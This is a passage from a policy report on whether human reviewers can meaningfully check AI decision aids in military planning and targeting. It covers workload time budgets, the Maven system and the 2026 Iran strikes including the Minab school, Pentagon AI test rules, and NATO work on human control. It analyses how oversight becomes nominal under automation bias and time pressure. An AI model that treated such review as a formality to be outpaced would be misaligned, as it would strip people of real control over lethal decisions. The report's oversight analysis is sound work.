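| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 330 | 15 | 1,050 |

The plain average is 330 ÷ 6, or 55, and the weighted score is 1,050 ÷ 15, or 70. A contract that set a limit of 60 would have to specify which score the limit applied to. The plain average understates the workload of desk work in particular, because the low rating for physical demand pulls it down.

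The performance rating causes a more serious problem. A major who briefed the northern bridge without noticing the damage would think the task had gone well. A major who found the newer report, rejected the ranking and briefed late would probably report more effort, more frustration and worse performance. The index could therefore favour a version of the tool whose errors nobody notices. The index is useful for comparing two designs, provided the testers also report how many planted errors the officers missed with each.

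Pilots often give a single workload rating instead. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reprints A. H. Roscoe's ten-point scale. The pilot works through questions such as whether they could complete the task and whether the workload was tolerable. The worst score means the pilot abandoned tasks. An officer can answer in seconds, so the scale is practical during a long exercise. But a major who skimmed three of the four plans might still say they could complete the task, taking "the task" to mean the briefing. The tester would have to define the task as fully checking all four plans.

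Testers can measure spare capacity directly by giving the officer a simple secondary task, such as acknowledging radio calls, and timing the responses. If the officer answers in four seconds when idle and nine during the audit, the audit is using up attention needed for the radio. The secondary task itself adds some load, though a spoken call interferes less with reading than a text message would. This measure can also reward neglect, since an officer who gives up on checking will answer the radio faster.

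### A time budget for checking

The simplest measure is the time a person's tasks require divided by the time available. Contractors already have to compare the two in their workload analysis. For the river crossing, the ratio is 96 ÷ 40, or 2.4. Any ratio above 1 means at least one task will be late, shortened or left undone.

Suppose that after the crossing the division uses the same tool to recommend changes to the plan, such as rerouting a convoy. It produces 12 recommendations an hour, and each takes the major four minutes to check. The major also has 20 minutes of other duties every hour. The total is 12 × 4 + 20 = 68 minutes of work per hour, or 1.13 times the time available.

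If the major checks every recommendation properly, eight more minutes of work pile up each hour, leaving the major 64 minutes behind after an eight-hour shift. If the major keeps up by skipping checks, 16 of the shift's 96 recommendations go through unchecked.

| Situation | Minutes of work per officer per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 12 × 4 + 20 = 68 | 1.13 |
| The tool sends 10 recommendations an hour | 10 × 4 + 20 = 60 | 1.00 |
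| The tool sends 6 recommendations an hour | 6 × 4 + 20 = 44 | 0.73 |
| The major spends 2 minutes on each check | 12 × 2 + 20 = 44 | 0.73 |
| Two officers take half the recommendations each | 6 × 4 + 20 = 44 | 0.73 |
| Two officers both check every recommendation | 12 × 4 + 20 = 68 | 1.13 |
| Two of the 12 are wrong and take 10 minutes each | 10 × 4 + 2 × 10 + 20 = 80 | 1.33 |

Three of these situations have a ratio of 0.73, but in one of them the major has halved the time for each check. All three would meet a requirement that limited only the ratio. Such a requirement could even encourage the worst one, because a program can shorten the checks for free but would have to pay a second officer's salary.

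The requirement therefore has to set the checking time first, and testers can use the planted errors described earlier to find it. Suppose officers catch 60 per cent of the errors when they have two minutes, 92 per cent with four minutes and 94 per cent with six. If the contract requires them to catch more than 90 per cent, four minutes is the shortest of the three times that is long enough. Testers should not base the checking time on how long officers spend in ordinary use. People fit their checking into whatever time they have, so a ratio based on observed times will seldom go far above 1, however badly they are rushed.

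Once the checking time is settled, the program can calculate how many recommendations one officer can handle per hour. If *L* is the highest acceptable ratio, *d* the minutes of other duties per hour and *c* the minutes per check, the limit is (60*L* − *d*) ÷ *c*. To keep a fifth of each hour free for surprises, a program would set *L* at 0.8, giving a limit of (48 − 20) ÷ 4, or seven recommendations an hour. At the original rate of 12 an hour, the division would need two officers on the task.

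The limit also needs a time window. Seven recommendations spread over an hour are manageable, but seven in the first ten minutes require 28 minutes of checking, and the last may be out of date before anyone reaches it.

A commander could object that a limit on recommendations may hold back the one that matters. This objection is strong for missile warnings, where a delay could be fatal, and much weaker for convoy routes. The program could let urgent items through, visibly labeled as unchecked. Or it could vary the checking time, with two minutes for each of eight routine recommendations and six minutes for each of four risky ones. That comes to 40 minutes, which with the other duties exactly fills the hour. But if the tool decides which recommendations are routine, the staff also has to check those decisions.

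### What Maven's speed figures measure

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, and the software company Palantir is its prime integrator. Computer-vision models mark possible targets on satellite or drone video. A user can select one, compare the weapons available to strike it, and order the strike, all in the same program. Language models help users query the data and develop courses of action, much as the division's planning tool does.

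CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

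These figures measure output and speed. They don't include workload scores for the 20 people or a count of the errors those people missed. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no error rates or review times to support this.

Maven probably removes drudgery. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said that before such software people spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent collecting it. Another official described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. If software takes over the collecting and the number of targets stays the same, analysts could spend far more time on each one.

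That gain disappears if the force cuts the staff or raises the number of targets far enough. If Cukor's percentages applied to the cell of 2,000, three of every 100 staff hours would have gone to analysis. A cell of 20 doing the same work has one hour for every 100 the old cell had, so even if its members spent all their time on analysis, they would have only a third as many hours for it as before. The example is crude, because Cukor was speaking loosely about analysts in general and the larger cell may have done other work. A program could replace both figures with measurements from its own staff before deciding how many people to remove.

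### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven reportedly helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 strikes in a day would be about 86 seconds apart on average. That spacing doesn't give the review time for each target, because teams work in parallel and may have checked some targets before the war. One person spending thirty seconds on each of 1,000 targets would finish in a little over eight hours. At thirty minutes each, it would take about 21 people working around the clock to finish in a day. Both review times are compatible with the 86-second spacing, and only a record of who reviewed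 each target, and for how long, could show which is closer to the truth.

The pace of US strikes in Iran shows how much the demand on reviewers can vary. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan notes in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, and the first day ran at roughly three times that rate. A time budget based on the average would have been badly wrong for the first day.

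Brennan also reports that the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, credited AI with reducing processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that threat intelligence now reaches aircrews in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. This clearly benefits aircrews, who can't use a warning until it arrives, and nobody needs those minutes for judgment. Cutting the same amount of time from the review of a target is different, because a person may need some of that time to notice a mistake.

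Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, likewise told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence and confirm that targets are legitimate (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). He gave no figure in minutes, so his remark doesn't establish how long reviewers had.

### The school in Minab

One strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts it at more than 170, mostly students.

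Press accounts agree that the US military was working from old information but differ on the part AI played. O'Connor summarises reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relies on the Los Angeles Times, describes the central failures as a missed note from an intelligence analyst, who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and systems that did not exchange data. The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish that Claude suggested the school.

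Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public information showed a school on the base and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Specialists can compare old and new images to find such changes, but military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested a comparison. Without one, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

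If that account is right, more time with the same old images would not have saved the school. The reviewers would have needed time to request newer images, and a reason to do so. A time budget should therefore include the time to find evidence outside the tool as well as the time to read what the tool displays. The major's budget should include time to search for a newer bridge report even when the ranking cites only the old one.

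Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that a Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed to the strike at Minab. Former officials told Newsweek that AI systems in the war generally performed largely as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Software can work as designed and still pass on an old error faster than anyone can check it. The Pentagon has not published the facts needed to determine whether this happened at Minab.

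In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, but the Pentagon had still not published the findings on 26 November. Until it does, the strike can't be used as proof that overloaded reviewers or automation bias caused the error.

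The number of people available to check is also in dispute. Allam (2026) reported for ProPublica, in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the Trump administration ended a civilian-protection program in 2025, months before the war. The program's strategy had called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Current and former officials told Allam that keeping the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. Their judgment covers the whole year and doesn't show that the program would have caught the error at Minab.

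Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A second AI check could save reviewers a lot of work if it compares dates and images and flags only the conflicts. It could also give them another output to reconcile, or lead them to stop looking when it flags nothing. Central Command could test this by planting known errors in exercises run with and without the new check, then measuring the miss rate and the reviewers' time.

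Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools and so don't get them. Vendors may now be more willing to offer them. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described a new focus on civilian protection at Palantir in November.

### The September hearing

At a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation, and that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

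The testimony was more argument than measurement, but two of Mysyshyn's three conditions are easy to test: whether the officer had the newer report within reach, and whether the officer had the four minutes a proper check takes. The third, the ability to challenge a recommendation, is harder to test because it also depends on rank, orders and what happened to the last officer who delayed a strike.

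Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a faster kill chain can make it hard to tell whether a person exercised real judgment before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask whether people can audit a system's decisions afterwards. Chapa added that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can produce very different outputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

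Reconstructing what the reviewing officer did is much easier. Software can record when the officer opened a recommendation, which reports and images they opened, and when they approved it. The log can't show what the officer was thinking, and a file left open for four minutes may not have been read. But if the officer approved a recommendation twenty seconds after opening it, without opening any of the reports, the log would show that they had not done the check that the time budget assumed.

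## How operational testing examines the human-AI team

Before a unit receives a system, an operational test can reveal whether people rush their approvals, provided the testers examine the person as well as the software; a log from live operations can reveal this only after the fact. The Department of Defense's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office is independent of the program managers, issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to test systems that use AI. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and binds the services' operational test agencies, which run the tests.

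The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled. An aid that highlights vehicles on a gunner's sight would normally fit that description, because its developers would train it on thousands of pictures labelled "tank" or "truck". The division's planning tool does not fit, because it runs on a language model.

### The eight items on people and machines

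Test agencies must collect the data they need to judge whether a system is effective (a unit can use it to accomplish its mission) and suitable (the unit can operate and support it in the field). Paragraph 3.3.a(3) lists eight aspects of "human-machine integration" that inform this judgment.

| Item | What testers evaluate | Possible evidence on the gunner's sight |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Tasks | What the system, including the human, is meant to do, how, and what might prevent it | The steps from first sighting to firing, and where a wrong label could mislead the gunner |
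| (b) Usability | The interface and the user's experience of it | Whether gunners can switch off the labels in a moving vehicle |
| (c) Performance | Accuracy, unintended actions, response time and "workload" | The share of vehicles labelled correctly, and the delay before a label appears |
| (d) Prediction | How well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, within and beyond its expected limits | Gunners' forecasts of whether the aid will find a vehicle in clear air and in fog |
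| (e) Confidence | Whether there is confidence between user and system | Answers to a trust questionnaire |
| (f) Unexpected behaviour | Whether users recognise it and react in a way that prevents a bad outcome | How often gunners reject a label that marks a civilian truck as a tank |
| (g) Instructions | The instructions and resources that users receive | Whether gunners can learn the aid's limits from its handbook |
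| (h) Teaming | Whether the human-machine team is effective and suitable | Complete engagements by crews with and without the aid |

Items (d) and (f) are the department's binding rules that come closest to testing informed judgment. Directive 3000.09 requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, while item (d) requires testers to determine how well users actually understood the system.

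Suppose the aid finds 95 of 100 vehicles in clear air and 60 of 100 in fog, and a gunner predicts before each scene whether the aid will find the vehicle. A gunner who always answers yes would be right 95 per cent of the time in clear air and 60 per cent in fog without understanding the aid. Testers should therefore credit a gunner with understanding the aid only if the gunner's accuracy exceeds this baseline. The fog scenes will be the most informative, because a gunner can exceed the baseline by up to 40 percentage points in fog but only 5 in clear air.

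Item (d) expressly includes the moment when the system "exits the expected performance envelope", the range of conditions in which its developers expect it to work. The gunner has to notice when a fog bank has taken the aid outside that range, and testers can't check this unless someone has recorded where the range ends. Another paragraph helps by requiring test plans to account for conditions that may push the system beyond its "quantified bounds", since a program can't quantify a bound for fog without measuring the aid in fog.

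The word "unexpected" in item (f) is better read as including errors that look normal on the screen, such as when the aid marks a civilian bus as a troop carrier in the usual box and colour. The item's stated purpose is to prevent unintended "mission outcomes", and shooting at a bus is surely one. On this reading, testers can use the planted errors described earlier. The word also allows a narrower reading, under which a test agency could examine only visible faults, such as a label that flickers or freezes, and claim to have covered the item.

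The measure includes timing for the same reason. If gunners notice 18 of 20 false labels, but six of those only after firing, the useful score is 12 out of 20.

The Department of Defense also requires an independent set of test data, which the developer never sees and which can include "spurious or erroneous inputs". This data is mainly for testing the model, but the scenes that fool the model are also the ones to show gunners, and the vendor can't have tuned the aid to handle them.

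### What the manual leaves to the tester

None of the eight items has a threshold. The word "must" applies to collecting the data, so an agency that found gunners stopping 12 of 20 false labels would have complied as fully as one that found them stopping 19. An agency could still judge the sight ineffective because gunners stopped only 12, but another could pass it on the same result.

The manual covers both gunsights and missile defence, so it could hardly set one performance requirement for both. It could have required each program to set its own, and it partly does this for the software. The test strategy must include metrics for the model, such as accuracy, precision (the share of vehicles it marks as tanks that are tanks) and recall (the share of tanks it finds). Developers may have to retrain the model until it reaches the "required performance metrics". For the people, the test strategy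 must include a "human-machine teaming evaluation strategy", but the manual mentions no required performance there.

The rules on whether a test is adequate show the same imbalance. Agencies must define their own criteria, but the manual's two examples are how varied the test data are and how closely they match the real environment. An agency could meet criteria like these with 10,000 well-chosen images and still test the sight with only four gunners.

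Item (e) requires testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". Users can have this confidence whether or not it is warranted. Staff A and staff B, compared earlier, would probably both have reported confidence in the planning tool, although staff A caught far fewer errors. The item adds that users should be able to interpret the system's decisions, which is useful but doesn't ensure that they rely on the right ones. Less than three months later, DoD published its developmental-testing guidebook, which refers to calibrated trust. The eight items are expressly not a complete list, so an agency could adopt that term and its associated measures.

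Item (c) describes workload as a measure of "how much work the system can handle", which seems to mean the capacity of a machine rather than the demands on a person. Because item (a) counts the human as part of the system, an agency could measure how many labels a gunner and the aid can process together in a minute. That would be close to the time budget for checking, but it would not show how hard the gunner was working. An earlier paragraph provides a better basis for measuring mental load. It calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators to inform development.

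"Accuracy" has a similar problem. In item (c) it means how often the system performs its tasks correctly, which could include what the gunner does, but the glossary defines it as the percentage of the model's predictions or classifications that are correct. A tester who followed the glossary would report, for example, that the aid labels 95 per cent of vehicles correctly, and might never count how often crews fired at the wrong vehicle.

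The manual also includes the human-judgment principle. Agencies must evaluate a system against the Department of Defense's five AI ethical principles, and the glossary defines "responsible" AI by its "appropriate levels of judgment and care in a responsible manner". This definition is circular and leaves testers to evaluate an undefined quality. For more specific guidance, the department refers them to its Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of assessments for AI projects. Test plans for weapons must also satisfy Directive 3000.09, which requires a demonstration that people can exercise appropriate judgment. Results under items (d) and (f) would be the obvious evidence for both requirements, although the manual doesn't make this connection.

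The manual is stronger on software that changes. The program manager must set criteria that trigger further operational testing once the system is in service, and test agencies must help evaluate changes caused by model updates. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that traditional human-factors methods need adapting for this kind of continuing evaluation. A program could, for example, bring gunners back for more testing whenever an update changes how often the aid marks civilian vehicles. But agencies must also automate their tests as far as possible, which favours tests of the model over sessions with crews.

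### The exclusion of generative AI

Paragraph 1.1.b of the manual excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding good results, and generative AI produces new content such as text. The planning tool writes text, and its supplier probably used reinforcement learning to train the model, so the paragraph would exclude the tool for both reasons.

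The exclusion does not exempt the tool from operational testing. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* describes the parent instruction as covering all systems the department obtains through the Defense Acquisition System, by any pathway. If the Army buys the planning tool as a program, a test agency still has to judge whether it is effective and suitable. But Manual 5000.101 would not require the agency to find out whether the major can predict the tool's failures or recognise a bad ranking.

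Part of the exclusion is justified, because precision and recall require a correct answer for each case, and a river crossing may have several acceptable plans and no agreed best one. Detailed procedures for scoring a language model's plans would have been premature in 2024. But items (d) to (f) concern the user, who needs to notice a wrong recommendation regardless of how the model was trained. DOT&E could have excluded the model tests and kept these items.

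The boundary is also awkward for products that combine several kinds of AI. The manual would cover Maven's computer vision but not its language models. Yet it requires test strategies to consider the "combined outcomes" of a system's models, which is difficult if one of them is outside the manual's scope.

The manual covers hallucinations despite the exclusion. It requires test plans to account for them as a possible cause of abnormal operation, and its glossary defines a hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Even if this applied to the planning tool, it would not cover the error about the damaged bridge, because the tool's justification was faithful to the three-day-old report but wrongly left out the newer one.

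The exclusion still stood when last checked. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes changes dated up to 10 July 2026 and records no revision or cancellation of the manual. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, has no entry for the parent instruction after December 2024.

Meanwhile the department has put generative AI into wide use. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that Central Command used Claude through Maven during the war on Iran. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports officials' 31 August announcement that two more models would be available on the Pentagon's general AI portal.

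### The Chief Digital and AI Office's guidance

A test agency that wanted to examine the planning tool's users could turn to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, which announced four testing frameworks in May 2024 (CDAO, 2024). They cover AI models, HSI, systems integration and operational testing. The HSI framework covers 13 concepts, and its definition of calibrated trust would correct item (e) of the manual.

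The framework recommends that testers combine behavioural data with surveys and interviews. Suppose a major briefs the northern bridge plan without opening the newer report. The behavioural data show the omission, and a survey shows that the major was confident in the plan. In an interview, the major explains that a green border around the first-ranked plan seemed to mean that the intelligence section had confirmed it. The program would then change the border, whereas it might have ordered more training if it had only the behavioural data.

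It also calls for a submitted function allocation, which testers can compare with what they observe. If the allocation assigns the checking to the major, but majors approve most plans within a minute, the checking isn't happening, and testers can report this as a departure from the design. Without the document, a contractor could reply that nobody had expected a full check.

None of this is binding. Manual 5000.101 makes the office responsible for issuing guidance on testing AI, but the manual's references omit the HSI framework, which predates it by less than seven months. The framework notes that HSI is often an afterthought in test strategies. When HSI planning starts late, the agency has usually already fixed the number of crews and days, and a few officers on the last afternoon of an exercise can't provide the dozens of separate trials needed to support a claim about miss rates.

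*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, says that the department moved the Chief Digital and AI Office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025. The same under secretary is responsible for the HSI instruction and the developmental-testing guidebook, and so could align all three. But operational testers answer to DOT&E, which would have to agree before the better definition of trust could go into their manual. GAO also reports that the department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. If each program chooses whether to follow the framework, testers will find it hard to compare results.

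### Human Readiness Levels

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body, has produced one tool that could get HSI into test strategies earlier and is working on another. Its *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (ANSI/HFES 400-2021) uses nine levels to rate how far a program has developed and tested a system for its human users. The standard matches these levels to the technology readiness levels that the department already uses to rate how mature a technology is, and it treats a gap between the two as a risk to the program.

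The planning tool shows why the gap is worth tracking. Its language model may have served millions of office workers, which suggests very mature technology, but nobody has yet tried it with a division staff at night. A program manager who saw only the technology rating might think the tool was ready to field. A low human rating would show how much work remained. A contract could require both ratings to reach a stated level before an operational test.

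A rating on this scale reflects the work a program has done, so it can't replace a performance threshold. In the draft text of the standard, human-centred evaluation means collecting data to see how far the system meets "specified criteria", which the program still has to set. If the program set no limit on missed errors, a tool could presumably reach a high level while its users missed one error in five.

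The draft's definitions also fit automation bias poorly. They include "disuse", which is neglecting features that would help the mission, and "misuse", which is using features in ways other than intended. Ignoring the ranking would count as disuse, but an officer who accepts a bad ranking has used the tool as its designers intended, so neither term applies. The list of common performance measures includes error frequency, workload and situation awareness, but a program would have to add trust and reliance.

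### A proposed standard for testing people with AI

HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025) fits the problem much better than the society's other instrument, but it is still only a proposal. It describes a standard for Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation (HAISTE) that would cover any type of AI. Testers would have to consider how well people can work with the system, whether they can detect and respond to its errors, and how its presence changes their own performance.

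The requirement to detect errors resembles item (f) of the manual, but the proposal refers to situations where the AI is "inaccurate" rather than to "unexpected" behaviour. That wording would settle the question of the bus in the usual box. The requirement on changes in performance would justify a comparison group working without the tool. Testers might find, for instance, that officers who have the ranking read fewer reports than those who don't.

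The standard's planned contents include classes of human-AI error, how to write human-use requirements and develop scenarios, and methods and metrics. Testing would begin early in development and continue as the AI changes, and human readiness levels would mark the stages. The standard would not cover tests of the AI alone, software security or legal compliance.

A 12-member working group from the department, industry and academia has been preparing the outline since October 2024. In August 2025 HFES invited organisations and individuals to volunteer as reviewers, and it closed the list on 4 September. HFES still describes the standard as proposed. Its *Procedures for Canvass* (2024) requires the society to gather evidence of consensus among reviewers before the text can become an American National Standard. Even then it would be industry guidance, which binds a vendor only through a contract.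 A program office buying a planning tool now can use the three considerations but has no finished test method to cite.

### What published results measure

A program would learn a great deal from an operational test of a similar decision aid that recorded how its users performed, but published examples are hard to find. The main public source on operational tests is the annual summary from the testing office, DOT&E, most recently its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). On 30 July 2026 the office, which had earlier lost more than half its staff, removed the links to 25 years of these reports. POGO, a watchdog group that has put copies online, found the files still accessible on the department's website on 17 August. The Pentagon described the removal as a security measure. Two members of Congress have demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight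 concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

The closest published figures come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments with software that, like the planning tool, proposes courses of action. According to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software in the second experiment produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one vendor's output.

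An officer told Breaking Defense (2025) that some of the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. A plan with this kind of error, like one that relies on an old bridge report, looks sound to anyone who doesn't check that one fact.

The third experiment produced much better results. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best system's were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The colonel in charge said the team had observed no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with the subtle errors in earlier tests.

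These figures are strong evidence that such software can outperform people at drafting plans quickly, even though they compare the best system with typical human performance. But they measure software and people separately, and a staff with a planning tool will use both together. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) identifies this as a general gap in testing, which has focused on the technical product and neglected how integrating it with operators may affect performance.

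The gap matters more as the software improves. Suppose officers review 100 plans from a tool, 97 of them viable, and replace each plan they reject with one of their own, which has a 48 per cent chance of being viable. If they reject all three bad plans but also seven good ones, they keep 90 good plans and write ten, of which about five are viable. That leaves about 95 viable plans, fewer than the 97 they would have had by accepting everything. Even if they catch every bad plan, wrongly rejecting three or more good ones leaves them with fewer viable plans, on average, than not reviewing at all.

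The staff could do better by asking the tool for another plan instead of writing one. A raw count of viable plans also does not distinguish a plan that wastes fuel from one that sends tanks onto a damaged bridge, so a review that catches only the deadliest errors may be worthwhile even if it also rejects several good plans. An operational test could settle the matter for a particular tool by having experts judge the plans the staff finally chose, and by recording separately the bad plans the staff stopped, the good ones they rejected and the harm each mistake would have caused.

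## NATO research on human control of AI systems

A test that scores the software and the officers separately can't show whether the officers controlled their combined output. NATO researchers have worked on this problem for years under the name "meaningful human control". They apply the idea to AI-based systems in general, so their work covers planning tools as well as weapons.

### Research groups and standardization agreements

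Member and partner nations pool defence research through NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO). Each nation chooses what to contribute from its own resources, according to the front matter of NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025). One of the STO's seven technical panels, Human Factors and Medicine (HFM), deals with the people who use the equipment. Each panel sets up temporary, numbered activities, such as the task group HFM-330 and the symposium HFM-377.

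The resulting reports do not bind governments or companies. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* states that it should not be taken as the view of the UK Ministry of Defence, although Boardman and McNeish, who wrote it, both work at the ministry's research laboratory. A finding affects the division's planning tool only if a government adopts it as policy or a program office writes it into a contract.

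A NATO standardization agreement has more force because countries that ratify it undertake to apply the same standard, for instance to rifle ammunition or drone data links. Boardman and McNeish include standards among the means of securing human control but cite no NATO standardization agreement on the subject.

Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making allied machines work together but has not settled who has authority over them. Two allies might operate the same kill chain with different national thresholds for permitting lethal action, and it is unclear whose would apply. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system. That would help with rules such as a minimum rank for approving a strike, but much less with the "appropriate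 levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09, because a programmer would have no value to enter.

### From teaming to control

An earlier task group, HFM-247, studied how people and autonomous systems work as a team and identified continuous trust calibration as a research need. Continuous calibration matters for a planning tool whose supplier keeps changing the model.

A NATO exploratory team then tried to clarify the term "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 had popularised in the debate on autonomous weapons. Boardman and McNeish report that critics, including several governments at the United Nations, consider the term too ambiguous for policy or law. The team responded by describing control along six dimensions. NATO also held a workshop on the subject, HFM-322, and a task group, HFM-330, studied it for four years with at least 15 researchers from seven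 countries. NATO published the group's report in December 2025 and, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, publicised it on 14 January 2026.

HFM-330 adopted a working description of human control in which people have control when they can make "informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't, now or later. An earlier description by Boardman and Butcher referred to choices that enable "the best possible operational outcomes". The newer wording is better for testing, because a commander can be fully in control of an operation that fails through bad luck.

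Boardman and McNeish attribute to the earlier work a distinction between "meaningful" control, which serves legal and ethical obligations, and "effective" control, which serves military performance. The two usually go together, since an officer who spots the damaged bridge saves both lives and the operation. They can conflict when the software drafts better plans than people do, as in the US Air Force experiment described earlier, because a staff that often overrides such software exercises control at the expense of performance. A program therefore needs to decide which purpose a given review is meant to serve.

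The working description also covers only whether a person can choose, not whether they use that ability. Suppose the major has two hours, a clear screen and a link to the newer bridge report, but trusts the ranking and never opens the link, which is a common form of automation bias. The major has control under this description, but the brigade still drives onto a damaged bridge.

### The six dimensions

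The exploratory team treated each dimension as a matter of degree. The table applies them to the major in the river crossing.

| Dimension | What it asks | The major's position |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How far the user can choose from all the possible courses of action | Partial: the major can reject all four plans but has no time to write a fifth |
| Ability to affect the system | Whether the user can change its behaviour, at the time or in advance | Good: the major can rewrite the request and run the tool again |
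| Time | Whether the user can take in the information, decide and act | Poor: the audit takes 96 minutes and the major has 40 |
| Understanding of the situation | Whether the user's picture is accurate enough for an informed choice | Poor: the major believes the bridge can carry tanks |
| Understanding of the system | Whether the user knows where its information comes from, how good it is and why the system recommends what it does | Poor: nothing on the screen shows that the ranking left out the newer report |
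| Prediction | Whether the user can foresee how the system will behave in different circumstances | Unknown: it depends on whether training covered the tool's habit of missing late reports |

The planning tool does best on the ability to affect the system. This is also the easiest dimension for a vendor to demonstrate, for example by showing the button that rejects a plan. The tool's weaknesses in time and understanding appear only when someone uses it under pressure with messy information.

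Boardman and McNeish call this kind of arrangement "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little real influence. They also borrow the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they could not really control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An inquiry may well begin with the major if the major signed the plan.

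The six dimensions come with no rule for combining them. An average would be misleading, since perfect understanding is of no use to an officer with no time to act on it. Separate scores can also mislead. Suppose that, over 100 recommendations, an officer has enough time on 80, an accurate picture of the situation on 80, and a correct expectation of the tool's behaviour on 80. The officer meets all three conditions 80 times if they all fail on the same 20 recommendations, but only 40 times if each fails on a different 20. A test report would show three scores of 80 per cent in both cases, so testers should record the conditions for each recommendation and count how often they are all met.

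### Control before and after the decision

Operators are often described as in, on or out of "the loop". An operator on the loop watches a system and steps in when necessary. Boardman and McNeish consider this picture too simple and list conditions in which live supervision fails: an enemy jams communications, an attack comes too fast for a person to respond, there are more systems than people can watch, or there is more information than they can process. The major, with forty minutes for a 96-minute audit, faces the last of these.

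Their alternative is to exercise some control beforehand by limiting what the system may do, where and for how long. Before the night shift, the division's engineers could have set the planning tool to reject any crossing whose latest inspection was more than 24 hours old. The tool would then have had to find the newer report or drop the northern bridge, and the rule would have taken none of the major's forty minutes.

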